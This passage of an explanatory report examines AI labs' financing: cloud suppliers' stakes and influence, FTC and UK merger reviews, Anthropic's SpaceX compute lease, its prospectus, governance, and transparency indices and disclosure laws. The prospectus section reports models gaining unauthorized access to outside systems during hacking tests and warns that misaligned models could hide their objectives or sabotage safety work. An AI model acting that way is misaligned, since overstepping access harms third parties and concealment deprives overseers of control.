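Three of these four suppliers have invested in both labs. Nolan (2026) cites estimates that Amazon owns a mid-to-high-teens percentage of Anthropic. Google's 14% stake was worth about $135 billion at the Series H valuation. PitchBook (2026) warns that Amazon and Google are also the largest companies through which Anthropic earns revenue, since they sell its models to their own cloud customers. If either reduced its commitment, Anthropic could lose both an investor and a sales channel.

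These suppliers gain from a lab's rising valuation even before they sell any shares. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic stake, of which $12.3 billion came from revaluing the stake after the lab's latest round. If Amazon owned 15% of Anthropic, each $100 billion added to the lab's valuation would raise the value of its stake by $15 billion. A supplier could therefore gain by overpaying for a few new shares, because the higher price also raises the value of the shares it already owns. But other investors led Anthropic's 2026 rounds, which makes it harder for any supplier to inflate the price.

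### What suppliers received besides shares

Until 2025, outsiders knew little about the contracts behind these investments. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information for a study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. The companies supplied documents and written answers through September 2024. The agency's technology staff then studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

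The staff found several ways a cloud company could influence a lab without owning a majority of it. At least one contract gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, and at least one let its executives consult with or advise the lab. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Amazon and Google, by contrast, reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. This seems to have changed little, because Anthropic states in its prospectus that the holders of its non-voting Class N shares are mainly strategic business partners.

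Some terms restricted what the lab could sell. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly to software developers, so it couldn't use its own service to release a new model first or to attract customers with a substantially better one. Such a term protects the cloud company from being undercut by the lab it funds. It also limits the lab's ability to build its own customer base and depend less on the cloud company.

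The findings on information sharing are the most troubling for competition. At least one cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Engineers from one partner sometimes worked inside the other, and one respondent called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. A cloud company described its partnership as a bridge until it had a competitive model of its own. Another document mentioned the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

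Cloud companies can also use a lab's forecasts in their own planning. One wrote that its partnership offered a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs, which helped it decide what data centers and chips to build. Since all three cloud companies were developing their own AI models, they were learning about their competitors' plans. Bhattacharya and Chiesa's argument for confiding in a single financier is much weaker if that financier sells a rival product.

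In return, the labs got engineering support, access to business customers, and discounts that were sometimes much larger than those the cloud companies advertised. The deals may have made it harder for other developers to get chips. In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed AI chips for short periods but couldn't sign long contracts. The staff didn't know whether this had changed since.

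The published version of the study omits much of the information needed to judge these partnerships, including names and contract terms. It typically attributes a practice to "at least one" company, so readers can't tell whether the practice was an exception or occurred in all three partnerships. They also can't tell whether the company that saw weekly revenue was the one that planned to train on its partner's outputs. One company that did both would be a much greater threat to its partner than two companies that each did one. Also, an internal document about a plan doesn't prove that anyone carried it out.

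The staff didn't try to measure harm, and said that assessing competition was beyond their scope. Under these orders, they collected nothing from smaller labs, rival cloud companies or customers. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the study, and Ferguson became the agency's chairman three days after it came out. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the study's significance under the Trump administration uncertain.

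### The British decisions

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships as possible mergers. Under British law, it could investigate fully only if both the cloud company had gained at least "material influence" over the lab and either the lab's UK sales or the companies' combined share of a UK market was large enough. When the CMA reviewed the Amazon and Google partnerships, the thresholds were sales of more than £70 million or a market share of at least 25%.

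| Partnership | Date of decision | Why the agency didn't investigate further |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | UK sales and market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but had not since gained control |

All three cases ended before the agency had to decide whether the partnership harmed competition. Joel Bamford, a senior CMA official, said the Microsoft decision wasn't a clean bill of health. The three decisions are therefore better evidence about the limits of merger law than about the market. A cloud company can supply most of a lab's computing power and much of its money, and see its plans, without meeting the legal test for a takeover.

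The Amazon decision would probably come out differently today on the question of Anthropic's size. The threshold for UK sales rose to £100 million in 2025, but Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in one quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would need less than half a percent of its sales to come from the UK to meet the threshold. The agency would still have to find that Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, which it left undecided in 2024.

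### Playing suppliers against each other

A cloud company has less bargaining power over a lab that can buy compute elsewhere. Suppose a year of compute is worth $10 billion to a lab and costs a cloud company $6 billion to provide. If the lab has no alternative and the two sides split the $4 billion gain evenly, the lab pays $8 billion. If a second company offers the same compute for $7 billion, the first can't charge more than that. If switching would cost the lab $0.5 billion, the first company can charge up to $7.5 billion. If the second company has no capacity left, the price goes back to $8 billion.

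Changing cloud providers can be slow, and chips can be hard to get. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the move was still going on 17 months later. Software written for one kind of AI chip often has to be rewritten for another. Amazon and Google each design chips that, at the time of the study, were available only through their own clouds, so a lab that depended on those chips would have to change chips and clouds together. In 2023, some developers waited months for a cloud company to rent them AI chips.

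Even so, the largest labs have since become less dependent on single suppliers. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with new cloud capacity on January 21, 2025, four days after the FTC study appeared, but kept a right of first refusal, which let it match any rival's offer. It gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon's investment in OpenAI followed four months later. OpenAI evidently had enough bargaining power to leave the exclusive arrangement, though it made a very large purchase commitment in return.

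Anthropic has gone furthest in spreading its compute orders among suppliers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, breaks down the compute bill in Anthropic's draft prospectus, which could reach $750 billion. Google's and Amazon's clouds account for $111 billion and $110 billion, Microsoft's for $31 billion, and the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda for up to $86 billion. No cloud company gets more than about 15% of the total. Suppliers also see value in being included, and at least one told the FTC that its partnership ensured a major lab wouldn't train its models only on a competitor's chips.

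The number of suppliers still overstates Anthropic's independence, because at least another $160 billion is for Google-designed chips from Broadcom. Together with Google's cloud contract, at least $271 billion, or 36% of the total, depends partly on Google's technology. However, Anthropic no longer has to use all of those chips in Google's data centers. Augment describes a financing in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been arranging about $36 billion in debt for a company that buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the lab also plans to set up its own data centers.

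Very large rounds help a lab spread its orders among several chip suppliers, because the money reassures suppliers and pays for the engineering that different kinds of chips require. A lab with $2 billion may have to accept one supplier and whatever terms that supplier offers. Even a rich lab can remain exposed to pressure from a supplier whose investment in it is conditional. Google's and Amazon's Class N shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but together the two companies promised it up to $50 billion that depends on milestones. If those milestones include commercial targets that Google and Amazon can affect, the companies have some leverage that their voting rights don't reflect.

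### Renting from a rival

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's rival xAI. The first published price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX's final prospectus in June added that neither side could give notice during the first three months, and put the capacity at about 325,000 NVIDIA chips.

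SpaceX trains its own models, but it rented its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic, a competitor. Its stated reason was to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to its prospectus, quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays Bloomberg's account that SpaceX had trouble connecting the data center to its others because of network delays and mismatched chips. Both explanations could be true, since a data center that doesn't work well with the others is likely to stand partly idle.

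The price alone gave SpaceX a strong reason to sell. Refusing would have cost it about $15 billion a year in rent, so refusal was worthwhile only if xAI gained more than that by slowing Anthropic down, and Anthropic could have looked for capacity elsewhere. In *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that renting to those two companies now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and that Musk warned it might become more profitable than developing new AI. In Harris and Vickers' race model, a follower that falls too far behind quits. SpaceX has a more attractive option, because it can rent compute to the leaders while it decides whether to keep competing.

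The June figures are now out of date. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compare them with Anthropic's October prospectus:

| Term | SpaceX prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25B | about $3.1B |
| Maximum total | about $44B–46B | up to $120.5B |
| Earliest notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
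| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

At the new price, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the $5.6 billion it spent on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose the first part of the SpaceX capacity by early April and the rest by the end of May. Replacement capacity would come later. The timeline in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) includes $213.8 billion of other capacity that is conditional or cancellable, of which Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion by the end of September 2027.

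SpaceX would also have a lot to lose. A single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. Google, another large customer, pays $920 million a month but can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). If both left at the same time, SpaceX would have to find other users for a huge number of chips within months.

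The same exit clause can therefore favor either side. While compute is scarce, SpaceX can find a new tenant more easily than Anthropic can find new chips, so SpaceX's threat to leave is more believable and it can ask for a higher price. In a glut, Anthropic could leave for a cheaper supplier. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the contract's short term. By October, both sides had agreed to a longer period without an exit, which gave each some protection against the other leaving.

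Because SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic, it also knows how much Anthropic orders and when, which is a clue to its rival's growth. It may be able to see more, such as how Anthropic divides the chips between training new models and serving customers, depending on technical safeguards and confidentiality terms that neither company has described publicly. The FTC's findings on the cloud partnerships make this a reasonable concern, but they don't cover SpaceX.

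Companies that sell shares to the public normally have to file any contract on which their business substantially depends. On May 29, 2026, staff at the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic, including this lease. SpaceX's lawyers replied three days later that the company didn't depend on the agreements, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and other customers would readily take the capacity. SpaceX did not file them. In its August report, it told shareholders only that its cloud contracts generally had an initial period of "a number of months". The new dates became public in October through Anthropic's prospectus.

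## What share prospectuses revealed about labs that had been private

SpaceX and Anthropic disclosed their lease only because each was selling shares to the public, while a lab that raises the same money privately has to publish almost nothing.

### What US law asks of a company that raises money

A company that sells shares in the United States must either register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. One exemption lets labs raise unlimited sums from accredited investors, meaning institutions and people above certain levels of wealth or income. Within 15 days of the first sale, the company files a short notice called Form D, which lists its executives and directors, the amount sold so far and the number of investors. The company doesn't have to name the investors, state a valuation or attach accounts, and it can decline to give even a rough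 range for its revenue. Fraud is illegal in private sales too, but usually only the buyers see the company's statements to investors.

Under thresholds that Congress set in 2012, a private company must also start publishing accounts once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who aren't accredited investors. The earlier limit of 500 holders of any kind helped push Google and Facebook to go public. A lab can stay below the newer limit for a very long time because a venture fund normally counts as one holder, however many people have invested in it, and employees who received their shares as pay don't count. A round with 100 funds would take a lab only a twentieth of the way to 2,000 holders.

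Before selling shares to the public, a company has to file a prospectus with audited accounts, its main risks, executives' pay, its largest owners and important contracts. It can black out contract terms that it treats as private and that wouldn't matter to investors. SEC staff read the document and send questions, but the SEC doesn't judge whether it is accurate. Anthropic says so on the cover of its prospectus, as every company must.

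Companies can submit a draft prospectus confidentially and keep most of this review from the public. If the staff's questions are awkward or market conditions worsen, a company can drop the offering without showing rivals its accounts. According to AllMind, a company that goes ahead must publish the prospectus and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where it presents the shares to large investors.

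Anthropic used this procedure, and its draft had been with the SEC for 147 days when it gave notice of the public filing (Anthropic, 2026). *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced the shares on November 18 at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78. Ordinary investors had a little over three weeks to read the accounts before the pricing. Investors in the $65 billion round in May had seen no public accounts, although Anthropic could have shown them figures in confidence.

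### Anthropic before and after

| Subject | Known before October 26, 2026 | Disclosed in the prospectus or its November amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9B expected, from press reports | $11.6B |
| Money raised | $124.3B by the end of June | about $141B |
| Compute commitments | at least $145B in one list of known contracts | about $895.4B |
| Founders' voting power | unknown | 50.1% on most matters |
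| AI speeding up Anthropic's own research | by "less than a factor of 2", from its August risk report | expected to reach a doubling of the pace of progress |

Press reports had put Anthropic's first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, close to the roughly $4.7 billion in its prospectus. PitchBook-NVCA's count of money raised was further off, at about $17 billion below the total that Mowshowitz takes from the filing, though some of that money may have arrived after June.

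Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of its investors' $141 billion. Tully's figure is lower, at $122 billion, presumably because the two counted different kinds of holdings. By either figure, Anthropic had used up surprisingly little of the money.

Most of the losses in Anthropic's prospectus came from revaluing convertible notes and similar claims. *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, lists a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from these revaluations, and accumulated losses of $132.9 billion, of which about $113 billion did. Suppose a lab borrows $1 billion on a note that can turn into 1% of its shares. If the lab's value then rises from $100 billion to $900 billion, the note is worth $9 billion, and the lab records a loss of $8 billion without paying anyone.

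Without the revaluation, Anthropic would still have lost about $8.4 billion in the first half. Only $0.7 billion of that was operating loss, and the other $7.7 billion came from non-operating items. Anthropic's cash is a better guide than its net loss to whether it can pay its bills.

The first amendment to the prospectus, filed on November 2, added third-quarter results. Revenue rose to $17 billion, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company attributing this mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The short-term compute cost much more than the same capacity would have under a long contract. Before the filing, outsiders could guess that Anthropic was short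 of compute, but they couldn't see how much the shortage was costing it.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

The largest surprise was how much Anthropic had promised to spend. Estimates in late October ranged from about $500 billion to $800 billion, partly because Anthropic had left the total blank and readers had to add up individual contracts. A week later, the amendment gave the total as about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud had risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in that week.

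The $895.4 billion in payments equals about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's pace. This comparison overstates the burden, because the payments are spread over roughly two decades, Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts, and its revenue is growing quickly.

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than the billions it has committed to spend on compute. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. By the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic sold in the second quarter alone. The company has been offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum payment.

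So far, Anthropic's customers have mostly spent more. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers who paid $1 a year earlier now pay about $9. But price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

This mismatch affects the race because it gives Anthropic a reason to keep growing, whatever it thinks about the pace of AI development. Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. If it slowed down, it would still owe most of its rent for compute, whereas a lab that rented by the month could cut that spending.

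### Who controls the company

In its spring report, PitchBook treated it as unknown whether the founders would control Anthropic and whether its Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its powers. The Trust is a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, whose job is to help balance profit against Anthropic's public mission.

Through a special class of stock, the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Holders of Class A stock, the kind sold to the public, have one vote per share and divide the remaining 49.9%. A fund that bought 1% of all Class A shares would therefore have about half a percent of those votes and no say in electing the board's majority.

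Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) keeps the same structure. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them, and the Trust will run the company only after enough founders have left. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust is well suited to ordinary corporate governance but not to AI safety. Outsiders can now at least identify who could order Anthropic to slow down, which they couldn't do with confidence while it was private.

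### What Anthropic disclosed about danger

The business strategy in the prospectus is a better guide to Anthropic's aims than the mission statement in its charter. Mowshowitz says the core of this strategy is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is unusually long. In the October version, it fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

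According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during tests of their hacking abilities. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

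Anthropic also tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, could undermine this work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic adds that it may get worse at measuring whether its models are aligned, because they are getting better at hiding their objectives.

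### One paragraph, rewritten twice

Anthropic's most important disclosure about internal research appeared in stages. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of a passage on AI that speeds up AI development.

On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterward. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened. It also wrote that it might "imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy, although no current model had crossed it. On November 10, eight days before it priced the shares, it wrote that it had determined it met the threshold.

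The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years did at the earlier rate. AI, rather than extra staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. It based the November decision on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, which is why it could say a day earlier, in a report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think this model had met the threshold.

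Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. This is the best evidence that selling shares can lead companies to disclose information about safety as well as finances. An investor would want to know that a company expects its research to speed up this much, and that this brings extra safety duties. Securities law restricts what companies can say outside a prospectus while they are selling shares, which may be one reason Zinner found no announcement.

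The evidence behind the decision is still mostly private. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had already sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it removed such information because other developers could use it to move faster, a reason that still applies after a stock market listing.

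Anthropic said it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible, according to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The site also relays the skeptical view that a prospectus is partly an advertisement and that a company may gain by telling investors its AI will soon improve itself.

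### Why the warnings are hard to read

Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of stock market listings, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down, because the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business problems. They are applying different standards. A warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is extraordinary for a prospectus. But it doesn't indicate how likely such harm is, and it is mild next to the public statements of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

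Prospectuses list so many risks partly for legal reasons. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus contains an important false statement or misleads them by leaving out an important fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and its directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too. Specific warnings are a good defense, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. A long list is therefore weak evidence that the company considers any one risk likely.

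The same law discourages numerical forecasts. Listed companies have some protection if a forecast turns out wrong, provided they included suitable warnings, but that protection doesn't cover a first public offering. A prospectus is therefore unlikely to include a lab's honest estimate of the probability of disaster.

Changes between versions of a prospectus are more informative than the length of its list of warnings. US courts have allowed investors to sue over warnings that something "may" happen when it already had. That could be why Anthropic added on November 2 that it had missed an acceleration in the past. Lawyers are unlikely to let a company volunteer such an admission unless they think it is true.

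Another criticism is that a prospectus is written for investors rather than the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and that AI companies need a second kind of prospectus for the public. The filing's wording supports this. For example, where Anthropic warns that its models may advance faster than its safety measures, it lists the consequences as safety incidents, regulation, damage to its reputation and harm to its business. People who don't own shares would want to know how likely an incident is and who would be hurt.

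### Learning about one lab from another's filing

By May 2026, SpaceX had published a prospectus that gave the price of its compute lease to Anthropic, which had published no prospectus itself. InterCapital, an investment firm, later listed Anthropic's known compute contracts. Those with known values totaled at least $145 billion, including up to $45 billion for the SpaceX lease, for which InterCapital cites SpaceX's prospectus among its sources. The list omitted Anthropic's $30 billion commitment to Microsoft, which was also public, so even careful outsiders had an incomplete account of Anthropic's commitments.

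Anthropic signed or enlarged some contracts between that list and the later total of $895.4 billion, so the difference between the two overstates how much the company had been hiding. Still, one rival's filing had revealed more about Anthropic's spending than most of Anthropic's own announcements.

A company has to disclose what matters to its own investors, so how much it reveals about a lab depends on how much of its business comes from that lab. Rent from Anthropic was important to SpaceX, while a contract of the same size would matter less to Amazon. Small suppliers that list their shares may therefore reveal more about a lab than large ones do. A lab's investors can also reveal information about it, as when Amazon's accounts showed its gain on Anthropic's shares. A private lab can ask its partners for confidentiality, but they must still disclose what their duties to their own shareholders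 require.

OpenAI had still not published a prospectus in early December 2026, although Parekh had noted in June that it had already filed. SEC staff may therefore have been reading accounts for months that the public can't see. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios had expected OpenAI to publish its prospectus by the time Anthropic set its price, so that investors could compare the two. By late October, Parekh wrote that OpenAI's listing was expected in 2027.

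The delay gives OpenAI an information advantage. It can read what Anthropic pays for compute, how much revenue Anthropic gave up by lowering prices and when Anthropic could lose the SpaceX chips, while Anthropic has to estimate similar things about OpenAI from leaks. But Anthropic may benefit from having disclosed that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. As in Bolton and Scharfstein's model, a reserve that rivals know about can deter a price war, and figures in a prospectus are more convincing than those in a press release.

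### How far a listing ends secrecy

Going public ended most of the secrecy about Anthropic's finances and control, and revealed a decision about AI-driven research that the company hadn't announced elsewhere. But securities law doesn't require a lab to publish its training methods or let outsiders test an internal model. Where such information affects investors, a general warning may satisfy the law. AI safety disclosure laws require other information, and they can apply to labs that never sell shares to the public.

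A listing can also change what a lab does, since listed US companies have traditionally reported every quarter. Mills expects that pressure from public investors will bring Anthropic's commercial ambitions into conflict with its safety commitments. The third-quarter figures show that this pressure could either slow Anthropic down or speed it up. To report a profit, Anthropic could have rented less short-term compute, leaving less for research or customers. But its growth had also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47%, and the obvious way to raise growth is to release better models sooner.

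Investors were fairly tolerant of the loss. Anthropic disclosed it on November 2 and still sold its shares above the expected price range two weeks later. The founders' votes and the Trust's directors also make it hard for shareholders to force the company to change course. Shareholders can still sell, and if that lowered the share price, anything Anthropic pays for in shares would become more expensive.

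## What audits and disclosure laws let outsiders check

Outsiders who want to check a lab that has published no prospectus depend on what it chooses to reveal and on AI safety laws, most of which are new. Two recurring audits measure how much the leading developers reveal.

### Scoring what developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models, such as whether the company discloses how much compute it used in the final training run. Each yes earns one point. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers judged each answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies could then correct or add information, which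 raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Both changes in the average are hard to interpret. In 2024, the researchers began asking companies to write reports, and the companies used them to publish new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 questions. In 2025, the researchers replaced 55 questions, changed 36 and kept nine. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Without these four, the average would have been 49.

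Still, some companies clearly became more secretive. The start-up AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Google's fell by 6 and Amazon's by 2. All four faced the same new questions, so stricter scoring alone doesn't explain why Meta's fell so much further.

Companies reveal least about what goes into a model and what happens after its release. On average, they earned 15% of the available points for disclosing information about training data, 25% for data on how people use the model, and 26% for compute. They earned 69% for information about releases and about acceptable use, which customers need anyway. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four tested its risks before release and published the results at launch. Bostrom recommended almost the reverse, since he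 had more doubts about openness on capabilities than on safety.

The published results on capability tests are also hard to check. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

### Do richer labs disclose less?

Wan and colleagues found that the models thought to have used the most compute came from the developers that revealed the least about it. OpenAI and Anthropic earned none of the nine points for compute, while IBM and the business software company Writer earned all nine. But IBM said its model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer said its model cost $7 million to $8 million. Leading labs would give away much more by publishing the same details, so their silence fits Yosha's argument that firms with more valuable secrets guard them more closely.

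Funding is a poor predictor of the overall scores. Seven of the 13 companies are start-ups outside the big technology companies. From most to least money raised by the end of 2025, they are roughly OpenAI (35 points), Anthropic (46), xAI (14), Mistral (18), AI21 Labs (66), Writer (72) and Midjourney (14), which has taken no outside investment. The rank correlation between funding and score would be 1 if the better-funded company always scored higher and −1 if it always scored lower. For these seven it is about zero. Without Midjourney it drops to about −0.5, so the result depends heavily on one company. Even −0.5 could easily be chance, since with six companies the correlation would have to be close to −0.9 to be convincing.

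Other differences between the companies could explain the scores. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, and Anthropic and xAI didn't write one.

More seriously, the index leaves out the companies most likely to be secretive. Of the 23 developers contacted, ten, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and Apple, didn't take part and received no score. The index also excludes any developer that didn't release a model in 2025, so a lab that raises billions but releases no model can't lower the average, however little it discloses.

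### Disclosure and conduct

A company can earn a point for disclosing something even if what it discloses is bad. For example, it gets a point for publishing the level of risk at which it would hold back a model, even if that level is dangerously high. It can also earn a point for energy use by explaining that it doesn't have the figure and naming the cloud company that does.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also tries to judge conduct. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, published documents and a company survey. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The two best-funded independent labs took the top two places, but xAI, which had also raised tens of billions of dollars, came seventh.

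A company can score well on disclosure and much worse on conduct. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. The experts also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. A company that openly publishes a weaker promise loses no points on an index that measures only disclosure.

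These grades depend more on opinion than the transparency scores do. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only the averages, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The institute also campaigns for stricter AI rules. Because the experts relied largely on what companies published or told them, a careful company that discloses little may get about the same grade as a careless one.

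### What triggers a legal duty

Disclosure laws can force labs to disclose information they would rather keep private, but only the labs they cover. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets three main tests for which labs are covered.

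Under the compute test, anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or punish employees who work on these risks for warning the authorities about a serious danger.

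A frontier developer counts as "large" if it, the companies it controls and the companies that control it had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously, and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule.

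When a developer deploys a new frontier model by making it available to others, it must publish a report on the model. A large developer's report must include the results of its risk assessments. Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate or help develop the model doesn't count as deployment.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's compute and revenue tests but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It has no whistleblower section, but it creates a state office that can add reporting rules and must approve any change to the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries.

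New York also requires a large developer that is privately held to tell the state who owns 5% or more of it, which Form D doesn't require. A publicly traded one has to list only owners of 50% or more. Even the 5% threshold misses some very large investments, such as the $30 billion NVIDIA paid for about 3.5% of OpenAI in early 2026.

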